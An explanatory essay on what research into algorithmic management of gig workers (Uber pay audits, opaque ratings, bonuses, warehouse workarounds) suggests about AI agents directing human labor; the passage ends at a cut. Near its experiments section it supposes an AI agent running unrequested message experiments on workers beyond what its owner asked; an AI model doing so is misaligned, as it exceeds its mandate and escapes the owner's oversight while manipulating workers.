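# What algorithmic management of gig workers predicts about AI agents directing human labor

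## What is algorithmic management, and how does an AI agent differ from it?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign workers tasks, set their pay, and monitor, rate, reward and dismiss them. The best-known examples come from gig work, where people take paid jobs one at a time through the app of a platform, a company such as Uber or DoorDash that matches workers to customers and sets the terms. Researchers have studied algorithmic management in gig work for more than ten years. An AI agent is a newer kind of system that receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps toward the goal. In 2026 some AI agents began to hire and direct people in a few experimental shops and on online marketplaces for small tasks. These arrangements are too new to have a decade of evidence behind them, so the gig studies are the closest substitute. How far we can trust those studies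 as a guide depends on how similar AI agents are to the software that manages gig workers.

### The term and the six mechanisms

The term "algorithmic management" comes from *Working with Machines*, a study of Uber and Lyft drivers (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015). It refers to "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements that support the software in practice. The arrangements matter because a star rating does nothing to a driver until a company adopts a rule about what happens to drivers with low ratings.

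Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read drivers' forum posts and the companies' announcements. They matched the apps' main features to the roles of a human manager. The apps make decisions by pairing drivers with passengers, give information through a colored map of areas where fares are surging, and evaluate drivers by star rating and acceptance rate (the share of offered rides a driver takes). With this software, a few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

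In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed the research across many industries. They built on Edwards's (1979) account of workplace control, in which employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and found two ways that employers use software for each of these functions.

| Manager's task | Mechanism | What the software does | Example from ride or delivery work |
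|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restrict | Shows only some information and allows only some actions | Food-delivery apps let couriers choose only among the shifts and orders on the screen, and hid the rest |
| Direct | Recommend | Prompts the choice the company prefers | Uber analyzed braking and acceleration, and suggested when a driver might need to rest |
| Evaluate | Record | Collects detailed data on the work, often in real time | Uber tracked each driver's location and share of canceled and unaccepted trips |
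| Evaluate | Rate | Turns scores and data into a measure of performance | Uber and Lyft averaged the stars that passengers gave |
| Discipline | Replace | Removes workers and brings in others | Uber and Lyft could deactivate drivers with low ratings and acceptance rates, which closed their accounts |
| Discipline | Reward | Gives more to those who comply | Caviar, a food-delivery platform, gave compliant couriers more work, higher pay and more flexibility |

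Employers used foremen and rulebooks to do versions of all this long before apps. Kellogg and colleagues see the software as new because it records far more of the work, responds at once rather than in an appraisal that might come months later, has customers rate workers, and is harder for workers to understand.

### One delivery, from offer to rating

*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) combines records of 100,000 couriers on one of China's two dominant food-delivery platforms with 15 interviews.

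The customer picks a restaurant, usually within about three kilometers, and pays. An assignment algorithm then chooses the courier, whose app shows where the restaurant and the customer are. Couriers on "crowdsourced" contracts can refuse the order, but those on "specialized" contracts, who must meet minimums for time online and number of orders, cannot. Specialized couriers may offer an order to other couriers several times a day, but if nobody takes it within a few minutes, it returns to them permanently.

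Software also sets the deadline, often 30 to 60 minutes. The courier collects the food, rides to the customer, usually on an electric bike, and taps a button to close the job. The platform then pays crowdsourced couriers a fee based on distance and specialized couriers a fee per order. It also records each courier's on-time rate. Chen and colleagues list ratings and judgments by the system among the ways algorithms shape the job, along with assignment, deadlines and information.

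Uber and Lyft, as Lee and colleagues described them in 2015, worked much the same way. Uber offered a ride to the closest driver, who had 15 seconds to accept. There was no decline button, so drivers refused a ride by letting the time run out. Drivers kept a fixed 80 percent of the fare. After the ride, the passenger rated the driver out of five stars, and a low average could lead to a review or immediate deactivation.

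Software assigns the job, sets its time limit and determines what goes on the worker's record. The worker chooses when to log on and, under some contracts, which jobs to turn down. No supervisor has to act at any point, although the review essay *Algorithmic Management* points out that delivery companies do employ supervisors and team leaders.

### How common it is elsewhere

For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about their firms' use of such tools. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD's summary of the results, reports that 90 percent of managers in the United States said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 percent, and the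 figure for Japan was 40 percent.

These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad, as the OECD notes. The survey covered 15 uses, from drawing up schedules to keeping a leaderboard, and a firm counted if it had just one. Software that only logs working hours qualifies, and none of the 15 uses has to involve AI. The US figure would be high even under a stricter definition, since more than three quarters of the US managers reported ten or more uses. In the four European countries, 69 percent of firms used tools that instruct workers, and 35 percent used tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14 percent of firms used tools that punish poor performance.

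Outside gig work, a person usually stands between the software and the worker. *Algorithmic Management* sets out a scale from Wood (2021), which calls a system "conditional" if human managers step in when the software prompts them, "high" if it runs without needing them, and "full" if they cannot intervene. Most known systems are conditional, and ride-hailing is a rare case of "high". Having a person in between changes how workers experience the job. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, found that the human manager was the unpredictable part of the job for them, because the manager decided how to treat gaps and discrepancies in the tracking data. Ride-hailing drivers, by contrast, have reported more control over the people they deal with than over the software. Gig work is thus an unusually automated form of algorithmic management, which makes findings from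 it more relevant to AI agents than findings from an ordinary office would be.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Economists used the word "agent" long before AI developers did. In *Agency Theory*, Eisenhardt (1989) calls the party that hands over a piece of work the principal, and the party that carries it out the agent. In Jensen and Meckling's 1976 definition, quoted in Bocconi FinTech Lab's *Agency Theory*, the principal also gives the agent some authority to make decisions. Company directors act for shareholders in this way, as lawyers do for clients.

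The principal and the agent may want different things, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. A shop owner who is away all day does not know whether the assistant was polite to customers. Contracts are a partial remedy. The Nobel Prize's background paper *Contract Theory* (2016) gives the example of employment contracts that promise rewards for good performance. But a reward has to depend on something the principal can observe, which is often only a stand-in for what the principal wants. Platforms such as Uber cannot see everything that happens during a ride, so they track drivers' star ratings and how many rides they accept.

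An AI agent is a kind of software, but in economics an agent is anyone or anything that acts on another party's behalf, such as a driver, a lawyer or a program. When an AI agent manages people, there are two such relationships. The owner, meaning the person or company that sets the goal and supplies the money and tools, delegates to the AI agent, which then delegates to the worker. The owner may not see what the AI agent tells the worker, and the AI agent may be able to check what the worker did only through a photograph or the worker's own account.

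### Where an AI agent differs

Definitions of AI agents vary, but most involve autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and found that all of them included it, meaning the ability to act without step-by-step direction. In today's agents, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses what to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users often state an agent's goals in ordinary language, and the agent can use tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory.

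The largest difference from a platform's system is that an AI agent chooses how to carry out a task. Uber's engineers decided that there would be an offer, a countdown, a fare and a rating, in that order, and the software fills in the values. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), an agent's language model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task. The paper reports that some tasks took a handful of steps and others thousands. An owner who asks an agent to have a shop ready by Saturday leaves it to decide whether to hire a painter, pay overtime or postpone a delivery, and may learn which it chose only afterward.

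The first difference a worker would notice is that they can ask an AI agent a question in plain words and get an answer, though the answer may be false or incomplete. The driver in 2015 got a pin on a map, a driving time and a countdown, with no reason for the assignment and little direct contact with anyone at the company. Some platforms did send messages. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, had a chatbot that posted a warning when words such as "Skype" or "phone" appeared in a chat with a client, but a worker could not usefully argue with it.

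The comparison is less one-sided for memory. Platforms keep long, exact records of a narrow range of data, such as locations, times, cancellations and scores. An AI agent can also use what people wrote to it, so a worker's remark on Monday about a sick child could affect Thursday's schedule. But it can do this only if its developer or owner has given it a way to store such remarks, and an agent without adequate storage may have less information about a worker's history than a delivery app does.

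AI agents can also take on a wider range of tasks than algorithmic management systems. A ride-hailing system handles rides. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent asked to arrange an overseas vacation, which would compare destinations, judge which one suits the traveler's budget, book flights and rooms, and arrange the visa. In a workplace, one system with the same breadth could write the job advertisement, interview the applicants, order the stock and set the rota. Its instructions to a worker could then depend on things well outside that worker's job.

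Finally, algorithmic management and AI agents differ in who sets the objective. A platform sets one objective for its whole workforce, writes the software and takes a share of each payment, so workers at least know which company they are dealing with. An AI agent gets its goal from its owner, perhaps in a single sentence, while another company trained the model and shaped how it behaves. The worker may not know who the owner or that company is. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI systems at work and point out that the person dealing with the system may not be the one who chose how much autonomy it has, or the one who benefits from it.

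### A difference of degree

Platforms' software is more than a fixed list of rules. Kellogg and colleagues describe employers' systems that use machine learning to find patterns in workers' data without explicit instructions. They also describe companies that run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a feature to see which works better. Stark and Vanden Broeck's *Principles of Algorithmic Management* argues that algorithmic management is distinguished by its view of machines as capable of learning, and rejects the common view that it is an old style of supervision made faster. A pay formula that a company adjusts every week based on experiments is already partway to a system that looks for its own ways to reach a goal.

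Not all AI agents are free to improvise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as a scale and distinguish agents that only carry out a predefined workflow from those that act independently. A delivery company could use a language model to dispatch couriers but let it choose only which courier to send. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) accordingly treats language models that manage people as a specialized form of algorithmic management, not as a new category.

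The technical distinction can matter even less to workers. In their 2026 interviews, Lee and colleagues classed a system as a manager if its output had become the instruction everyone was expected to follow, however little autonomy its designers had given it. An ordinary scheduling program counts as a manager by that standard.

Because the two kinds of manager overlap, each finding from gig research has to be considered separately. A finding carries over only if whatever caused it is also present when an AI agent manages. Drivers in the 2015 study often refused distant pickups that made no sense to them, yet one accepted a trip of 17 miles to a passenger because so few other drivers were out. The refusals happened partly because the app gave no reasons, and an AI agent might give them. Gig workers are also easy to replace, because many people are waiting for work. Kellogg and colleagues report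 that many online labor platforms had three times as many contractors as clients, and an AI agent that hires from the same pool will find the same surplus.

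## What are gig workers not told, and what does it cost them?

The Uber drivers who refused distant pickups in 2015 did not know why the app had offered them. This was a small part of an information asymmetry, in which one side of a transaction knows things that matter to the other side and does not share them. At one time or another, gig platforms have withheld where a job goes, what it pays, what the customer is paying, how the software calculates ratings and how it chooses who gets a job. *Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this asymmetry as a strategy common to gig platforms of every kind, which track their workers extensively and intentionally keep the data to themselves. Workers still have to make decisions that depend on the missing facts, and when they guess wrong, they usually waste fuel or time, or lose income.

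### Accepting a ride without knowing where it goes

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) is a nine-month study of Uber drivers, mostly in the United States. Rosenblat and Stark collected about 1,350 items, largely posts from five online drivers' forums, and interviewed seven drivers in depth. They acknowledge that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. The study therefore cannot establish how common a complaint was, but it is more reliable on how the app worked, because drivers' screenshots and Uber's messages documented it.

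Uber's app didn't show drivers the destination or the fare until they accepted a ride. A driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, described traveling 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. Short rides paid little. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 percent of the remaining $4, which left the driver with at most $3.20 to cover fuel, the car and the time spent getting to the passenger. Long rides could also pay poorly. A driver who worked around New York wanted to refuse afternoon trips to Kennedy airport, which could take three hours and pay $40.

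Drivers who canceled unprofitable rides risked losing their accounts, because Uber required a low cancellation rate, such as 5 percent in San Francisco, and an acceptance rate of 80 or 90 percent. Drivers therefore bore the risk that a ride would cost them more than it paid, even though Uber set the price.

Drivers who can see the destination may avoid certain neighborhoods, which Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge is a reasonable argument for hiding it. The argument is weaker for hiding the fare, which shows roughly how long a trip is but not where it ends. Uber has since changed the app, and says all its drivers now see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*.

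Drivers also had to decide where to wait using unreliable information about demand. The higher fares on Uber's surge map depended on the passenger's location, not the driver's, so a driver could enter an area where fares were 3.5 times the normal rate and get a request from the next area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers headed for the same area that the higher fares disappeared. Uber also sent messages predicting busy periods, in much the same language it used for demand it had measured. One driver complained that everything was dead on what Uber had called the biggest night of the year. A support representative replied that the prediction came from previous years' data and would never be completely accurate. Uber did not pay drivers to wait, so the wasted evening was the driver's loss.

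### A rating formula that freelancers could not work out

In 2015 Uber calculated a driver's rating as the average of the last 500 rated trips. Even with this simple formula, drivers reported that their ratings fell when they had changed nothing. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) studied a freelancing platform that kept its formula secret. The research took more than three years and combined interviews, archival data and Rahman's observations as a registered user.

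In *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), Rahman explains why the platform hid how it scored freelancers. Freelancers could easily game the original system, and nearly everyone had close to five stars, so ratings did little to help clients choose between candidates. The platform then introduced a new score without disclosing how it worked. When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some fell although nothing seemed to have gone wrong, and some stayed the same. One of the most successful freelancers compared it to getting a grade in a class without knowing the criteria. Those who thought they had worked out the formula could not confirm it, because either the algorithm had changed or other people had had a different experience. Freelancers also could not appeal their scores.

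Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores and others used the platform less, depending on how much they needed it for work and whether their scores had fallen. Those who relied on it and had seen their scores drop tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, even though the platform could suspend them for it. Those who relied on it less looked for other sources of work, but no other platform offered the same access to clients. In an earlier thesis, *Invisible cages*, Rahman (2019) calls this kind of behavior "superstitious reactivity" because people acted on beliefs about the algorithm that they could never check.

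The harm to the freelancers went beyond individual bad jobs, since they could not tell which efforts would improve their chances of getting work. Interviews and observation show this harm but cannot measure its size. The platform kept its criteria secret because workers who know exactly what a manager measures can aim for the measure instead of doing better work. An AI agent that rates people has the same reason to keep its criteria secret.

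### Getting the data out of Uber

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, is the most detailed attempt to measure the cost. The researchers audited Uber's pay in the United Kingdom before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. Under this system, a formula that Uber does not disclose sets the customer's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

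Uber used to base the price on time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25 percent, so drivers could work out from their earnings what the customer had paid. It began introducing dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and, according to drivers, had extended it across the UK by that summer. The formula uses the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not named. Uber's share of the customer's payment, called the take rate, now varies from trip to trip. Uber also removed customers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

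The researchers found the missing fares through access requests. Data protection law in the UK and the European Union entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The team worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, which drivers authorized to make requests for them. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver. The team obtained records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The files had no trip number linking a customer's fare to the driver's pay, so the researchers matched fares to pay by timestamp and checked the fares with drivers.

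Access requests have a large advantage over other ways to audit an algorithm from outside, which often rely on screenshots or on what anyone can see in an app. These records came from Uber's own systems and included figures that the app did not show to drivers. But Binns and colleagues warn that platforms often respond only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers. The company also controls the format of the data. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, a field that had shown the customer's fare no longer did, so the audit has no take rates for the year immediately before dynamic pricing.

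### Lower pay and longer waits

Hourly pay depends on what counts as working time. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and available for work, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. The audit used both definitions.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
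| Average hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Average hourly pay of 114 drivers with data throughout, including waiting time | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The first two rows compare the year before with the year after, in inflation-adjusted pounds, without deducting drivers' costs for fuel, insurance and maintenance. Pay fell by 14 percent on the tribunal's definition but by only 3 percent on Uber's. Much of the difference comes from waiting time. Drivers' unpaid time on standby has risen by more than an hour a week since 2022, and in most months since 2023 they have spent longer waiting for a job than carrying passengers. An extra driver costs Uber almost nothing while waiting but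 leaves less work for the other drivers.

Fifteen drivers discussed their data with the researchers at a workshop, and some blamed the long waits on a surge in recruitment. They also wondered how the app decided whom to offer a trip. One described turning down two offers, hearing nothing for a while, and suspecting that the system was ignoring drivers who refused. The driver decided to accept the next trip "whether it suits me or not". Believing in such a rule can change what drivers do even if the rule does not exist. Delivery workers also do not know how platforms allocate tasks, according to *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work* (Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026).

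Drivers joining and leaving affect the averages for all 258 drivers, so the researchers also looked at 114 drivers who had data from a year before the change through a year after it. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and the researchers found no clear differences in their hours or years of experience. Drivers who did better tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. Binns and colleagues describe the drop for the 114 drivers as larger than for the whole sample, but their published figures are 8 percent for the 114 and 14 percent for all 258. The two figures may not be comparable, because the researchers do not state whether they adjusted the smaller group's pay for inflation.

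### How a stable average can hide a larger cut

Uber has said that its share of fares has been stable for years, and the audit's mean take rate of 25 percent supports this. But the mean gives every trip equal weight, whether the customer paid £5 or £50. An invented example with three trips shows why this matters.

| Customer pays | Platform's take rate | Platform keeps | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
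| £10 | 10% | £1.00 | £9.00 |
| £10 | 15% | £1.50 | £8.50 |
| £40 | 50% | £20.00 | £20.00 |
| **£60 in total** | **25% on average** | **£22.50** | **£37.50** |

The three take rates average 25 percent, yet the platform keeps £22.50 out of £60, or 37.5 percent. With a fixed commission of 25 percent, it would have kept £15. A driver who knows only the average take rate cannot tell which of these amounts the platform kept.

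Uber's actual take rates followed a similar pattern. Its cut exceeded 50 percent on some trips, while on others it paid the driver more than the customer had paid, which lowered the mean. The more a customer paid, the larger Uber's share tended to be, and the less the driver earned per minute. Only 46 percent of drivers still received an average of 75 percent or more of the fare. Under a fixed commission, drivers had earned more whenever a customer paid more. Dynamic pricing ended that link, and drivers could no longer see the customer's price, so they could not tell how the extra money was divided.

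Binns and colleagues measured the overall effect by calculating Uber's surplus, the revenue left after paying the driver, for each hour that drivers spent on trips or on the way to them. It rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. Uber still has to pay for staff, software and other overheads out of this surplus, so it is not profit. The comparison is looser than the one for hourly pay because it sets January 2020 to February 2022, which included the worst of the pandemic, against March 2023 to October 2024, and the paper does not mention an adjustment for inflation. UK prices rose quickly between those periods, so inflation probably accounts for some of the rise.

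### Whether experience can replace the formula

Experienced drivers do not need to know a pay formula if they can predict what a trip will pay. To find out whether dynamic pricing had made this harder, the researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They trained each model on one year's trips and tested it on a later year's. A score of 1 meant perfect predictions, 0 meant the model did no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score meant it did worse.

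A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 when predicting pay in 2022. A model trained on trips from 2022 scored minus 54 on trips from 2023, after dynamic pricing began, meaning its squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average pay. But a model trained on trips from 2023 scored 0.89 on trips from 2024, so the new formula was consistent enough to learn, at least for software with the pooled records of hundreds of drivers. Binns and colleagues see the models' performance as an upper limit on what an individual driver could work out, and suggest that drivers may slowly rebuild their knowledge if the formula does not change again.

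The test is weaker evidence than the drop from 0.84 to minus 54 suggests. The paper reports that models trained on data from before 2022 predicted pay under dynamic pricing poorly, but its results include several exceptions. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless, these models should have failed too. The drop may be due to a change in the contents of Uber's files in 2022 and 2023, since a simple model can go badly wrong when one of its inputs changes meaning. Drivers very likely lost some ability to predict their pay in 2023, but the test does not reliably show how much.

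### What the audit can establish, and Uber's reply

The 258 drivers were volunteers out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who had had problems with the company may have been more likely to sign up. They were similar in sex, and roughly similar in age, to drivers in other data. Worker Info Exchange, which recruited them and helped choose what to measure, campaigns against Uber's pay practices and, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), has called for a ban on dynamic pay. These concerns don't affect the payment records themselves, but they are a reason to want a similar audit of a random sample.

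A more serious limit is that Uber introduced dynamic pricing everywhere in the UK within months, leaving no comparison group of drivers on the old system. The variable take rates are a direct result of the new pricing, because the old commission was fixed. But Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in hourly pay might also reflect changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers. OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the algorithm "directly led" to lower earnings, which this audit cannot prove.

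Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false". It pointed out that UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, and told TaxiPoint that this was up on the same period a year earlier. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or they drive for longer. Uber also noted that drivers get a weekly summary of their share and Uber's. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average take rate in the app, calculated after deducting passenger discounts and some fees, which the audit did not deduct. Drivers still do not get the take rate for each trip. In its replies reported by the BBC and TaxiPoint, Uber did not give its own figures for hourly pay, although it has the records to calculate them for every driver.

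### Does Uber pay drivers differently for the same trip?

The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues that platforms practice "algorithmic wage discrimination" by paying individuals different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas based on data about each worker. A platform could offer less to a driver with a record of accepting low offers, much as shops charge each customer as much as that customer is willing to pay. Dubal also compares the work to gambling, because people who cannot predict their pay cannot rely on working harder to become more secure. Secrecy makes the practice easier, since drivers who could compare offers would notice the differences and might refuse the lower ones.

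Some of the evidence fits this account. In 2015 Uber offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly rate if they accepted 90 percent of requests and met other conditions. Rosenblat and Stark report that Uber did not disclose how it chose these drivers, although support staff said the offers rotated between groups to be fair. More recently, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behavior. Personalized pay might also explain the split between the 93 drivers who lost and the 21 who gained.

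None of this proves that Uber pays two drivers different amounts for the same trip because of what it knows about them. The chief executive may have been talking mainly about sending different trips to different people, and the 21 drivers who gained may have worked in better areas or at better times. One of the prediction models, trained and tested on trips from 2024, explained 89 percent of the variation in pay from details of the trips. This leaves limited room for very large personal differences, but modest ones are still possible. Most of the variation is between short and long trips, so a 10 percent gap between two drivers on an identical trip would hardly affect the score.

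There is therefore good evidence for part of Dubal's argument. Pay became harder for drivers to understand, and drivers who had earned similar amounts began to earn different amounts. It is still unclear whether Uber uses personal data to pay some drivers less. To find out, researchers would need to compare the offers several drivers received for the same trip at the same moment, including those they turned down.

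### When the customer does not know either

Workers can also be harmed by what a platform does not tell its customers. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 food couriers and 23 customers in China about the live map that shows customers the courier's location, route and predicted arrival time. The map does not show that the restaurant is running late, that the platform has given the courier several orders at once, or that the courier has lost phone signal.

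When customers lacked context for what they saw on the map, many blamed the courier. One saw a courier turn around and stop somewhere else, and concluded that he was "playing tricks". Couriers take such suspicions seriously because complaints can lead to fines and fewer orders. Some had begun to work in ways that would look right on the map. One stuck to the app's default route and avoided faster shortcuts through areas without signal, where he would vanish from the customer's screen. Another sometimes delivered a more distant order first because its status looked more likely to prompt a complaint. The missing context therefore made couriers look worse and slowed deliveries.

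An AI agent that tracked a worker by location data could make the same mistake as these customers, unless it also had the restaurant's records or asked the worker what had happened. Meng and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply outside China, where penalties for complaints can differ, and that they cannot tell from interviews whether platforms left the context out deliberately. Some of that context would be easy to add. One courier wanted the app to record automatically when he reached and left the restaurant, so that customers could see where the time had gone.

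## How do platforms steer workers, and how do workers push back?

Uber drivers choose their own hours and can turn down rides, but Uber still needs enough drivers in the right places at the right times. It uses pay, penalties and messages to steer their choices. Uber also hid fares, which made drivers less likely to refuse bad trips. An AI agent that hires people who are free to refuse work has the same problem and could use the same methods. Workers sometimes comply and sometimes look for options that the platform did not mean to offer.

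### Steering without orders

Ride-hailing platforms have offered bonuses, known as streaks, for completing several trips in a row. These bonuses can lead drivers to accept trips they would normally refuse, without the platform ordering them to. Suppose a driver will earn an extra $9 for accepting and completing three consecutive trips. After two, the app offers a third that will cost the driver $4 more in fuel and time than it pays. Refusing it would mean losing the $9 bonus, so the driver is $5 better off accepting.

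Penalties have a similar effect. A driver who must keep an acceptance rate of 90 percent can refuse only five offers out of 50. The short countdown on each offer also leaves little time to work out whether a trip is worthwhile. *'Don't take a poo!'*, a study of drivers' experiences with Uber's shared-ride service, UberPool, reports that Uber automatically sent UberPool requests to drivers who had not knowingly agreed to offer the service. Drivers could face penalties for refusing these requests.

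Customer ratings influence how drivers behave during trips. In *"Making Out" While Driving* (Cameron, 2022), a four-year study of ride-hailing drivers, some drivers gave passengers gifts and extra services to keep their ratings high, without a manager asking them to. The apps also send messages when a driver might stop working. A pop-up might suggest driving for another ten minutes to earn as much as yesterday, or tell drivers how much more they could make at a different time of day.

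### How small choices produce consent

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor, drove part-time for Uber for three years and interviewed 63 drivers over five years, according to the online business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. Most of the drivers liked the work, or at least preferred it to their alternatives, even though it offered little security, and Cameron wanted to know why.

Cameron says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling* that drivers are always making choices. In a typical shift, a driver might complete a dozen rides but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. The driver decides whether to accept a ride, which navigation app to follow, whether to chat and how to rate the passenger. None of these decisions changes the terms of the job, but each is a real choice, and together they give drivers a sense of control. Cameron calls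 the result "consent", meaning that people follow the rules with enthusiasm.

The idea comes from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in an American factory in the 1970s. Machine operators there earned a bonus for beating a quota, and treated this as a game they called "making out". Burawoy got caught up in it too, and concluded that people worked so hard because they wanted to win, and that neither fear nor the extra money could explain their effort. While they played, they did not question the rules, and the company got more output.

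Cameron found two such games among drivers. In the "relational" game, drivers tried to give passengers a good experience and used the app's ratings to keep score. In the "efficiency" game, drivers tried to maximize their hourly earnings and did nothing extra for passengers. They kept their own records because the app did not track those earnings accurately. Relational players tended to be friendly toward the platform and efficiency players hostile, but both groups put effort into the work.

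Breaking the platform's rules can also be part of a game. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*, Cameron describes a driver waiting outside college dormitories on the day before Thanksgiving. A ride to the airport usually paid $40, but the driver declined offers until one paid $160. The driver got a much higher fare, but also did what Uber wanted by staying online on a very busy day and taking a passenger to the airport. In a 2024 paper, Cameron argues that following the app's suggestions and manipulating it both leave drivers feeling skilled and in control, and that both serve the platform's goals.

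*Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) disputes that Burawoy's account fits today's workplaces. It argues that algorithmic management relies on closer surveillance and opaque decisions, and does not produce the kind of consent Burawoy saw. This argument has some merit, because it is hard to enjoy work as a game when the rules are secret. Burawoy's machine operators knew what they had to produce to earn a bonus, while the freelancers in Rahman's study could not find out how the platform scored them.

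Cameron's interviews also cannot separate consent from a lack of better options. Many of the drivers were choosing between gig work and jobs in warehouses or gas stations, and some would have stayed even if they hadn't felt in control. Those who hated driving may have quit before anyone could interview them. So the research is more convincing about why drivers put effort into a shift than about why they keep the job. If Cameron is right, an AI agent that lets people pick from a list of tasks should meet less resistance than one that sends them a stream of instructions, even if the pay is the same.

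### Experiments on workers

Platforms can use A/B tests to find out which bonuses and messages work best. *The Experimental Hand* (Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran, 2023) follows one of the world's largest online labor platforms through three stages of experimentation. At first the tests were explicit. Workers agreed to them and helped shape them, according to a summary by BlueSky Thinking, and they gained autonomy. The platform then began hiding its experiments, and workers lost autonomy. In the third stage, which Rahman and colleagues call "unbounded", workers came to accept the loss as normal.

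Employees in a conventional company can ask a manager or colleague what is going on. Rahman and colleagues point out that platform workers lack these relationships, which people have traditionally relied on to protect their autonomy. A freelancer who suddenly gets fewer offers has nobody to ask whether the platform is testing a new way of ranking workers.

The study covers a single platform, so it doesn't show how often other companies have gone through the same stages. An Imperial College London article that draws on it recommends industry standards for experiments, which would also let outside bodies audit the experiments. Audits would be easier on a platform, where engineers set up each test deliberately, than with an AI agent, which can run experiments its owner never asked for. For example, an agent might send a friendlier message to one worker and a stricter one to another, then keep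 using whichever gets faster replies.

### Tricks that workers use alone

Kellogg and colleagues call resistance to algorithmic management "algoactivism." It includes private workarounds, knowledge sharing in forums, coordinated gaming of the algorithms and open protest.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games*, the study of Amazon warehouse workers, has some of the best descriptions of workarounds. It draws on 16 interviews and two years of research on three online communities. Amazon measured the workers by how many items they scanned per hour. According to the workers' online discussions, new staff who collected items from shelves had to scan more than 200 an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. Workers who missed their targets could lose their jobs.

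The workers had many ways to raise the number. One printed copies of the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them all in one place to avoid walking to each shelf. Another, with ten copies of a book to put away, scanned one copy and the shelf ten times in a row and then shelved the whole pile, so the system recorded ten very fast scans. Workers who got a route with items spread far apart would log out for about five minutes, until the system gave the route to someone else. Friends at neighboring stations scanned items for each other during short breaks so the system would not record "time off task".

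These forms of gaming do not all have the same effect. The ten books still reached the shelf, so Amazon lost little except accurate data. Logging out to avoid a bad route left a colleague to deal with it.

The study divides the tricks into three groups by how far the worker accepts the system's goals:

- Workers who scan a pile of books in one go accept the target and only deceive the tracker. Most of the tricks were of this kind.
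- Workers who sit on a case of water at their station, because there are no chairs, quietly break a rule while keeping up their rate.
- Workers who clock in from elsewhere with a fake location, or hide in the restroom, refuse to play at all.

The researchers thought Amazon was unlikely to stop the tricks, because most of them supported high productivity. Cini reached a similar conclusion about Deliveroo's food couriers in Ireland and Italy, who broke the company's rules in ways that entirely benefited it. Cini calls this "compliant misbehaviour".

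This is risky for workers, because if managers use inflated scan rates to set the next target, everyone will have to resort to tricks to meet it. Burawoy's factory workers defended themselves against rising quotas by shunning colleagues who produced too much, whom they called "rate busters". Amazon's warehouse workers rarely had time to talk to each other, so they would have struggled to enforce such a limit.

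### Sharing what they know

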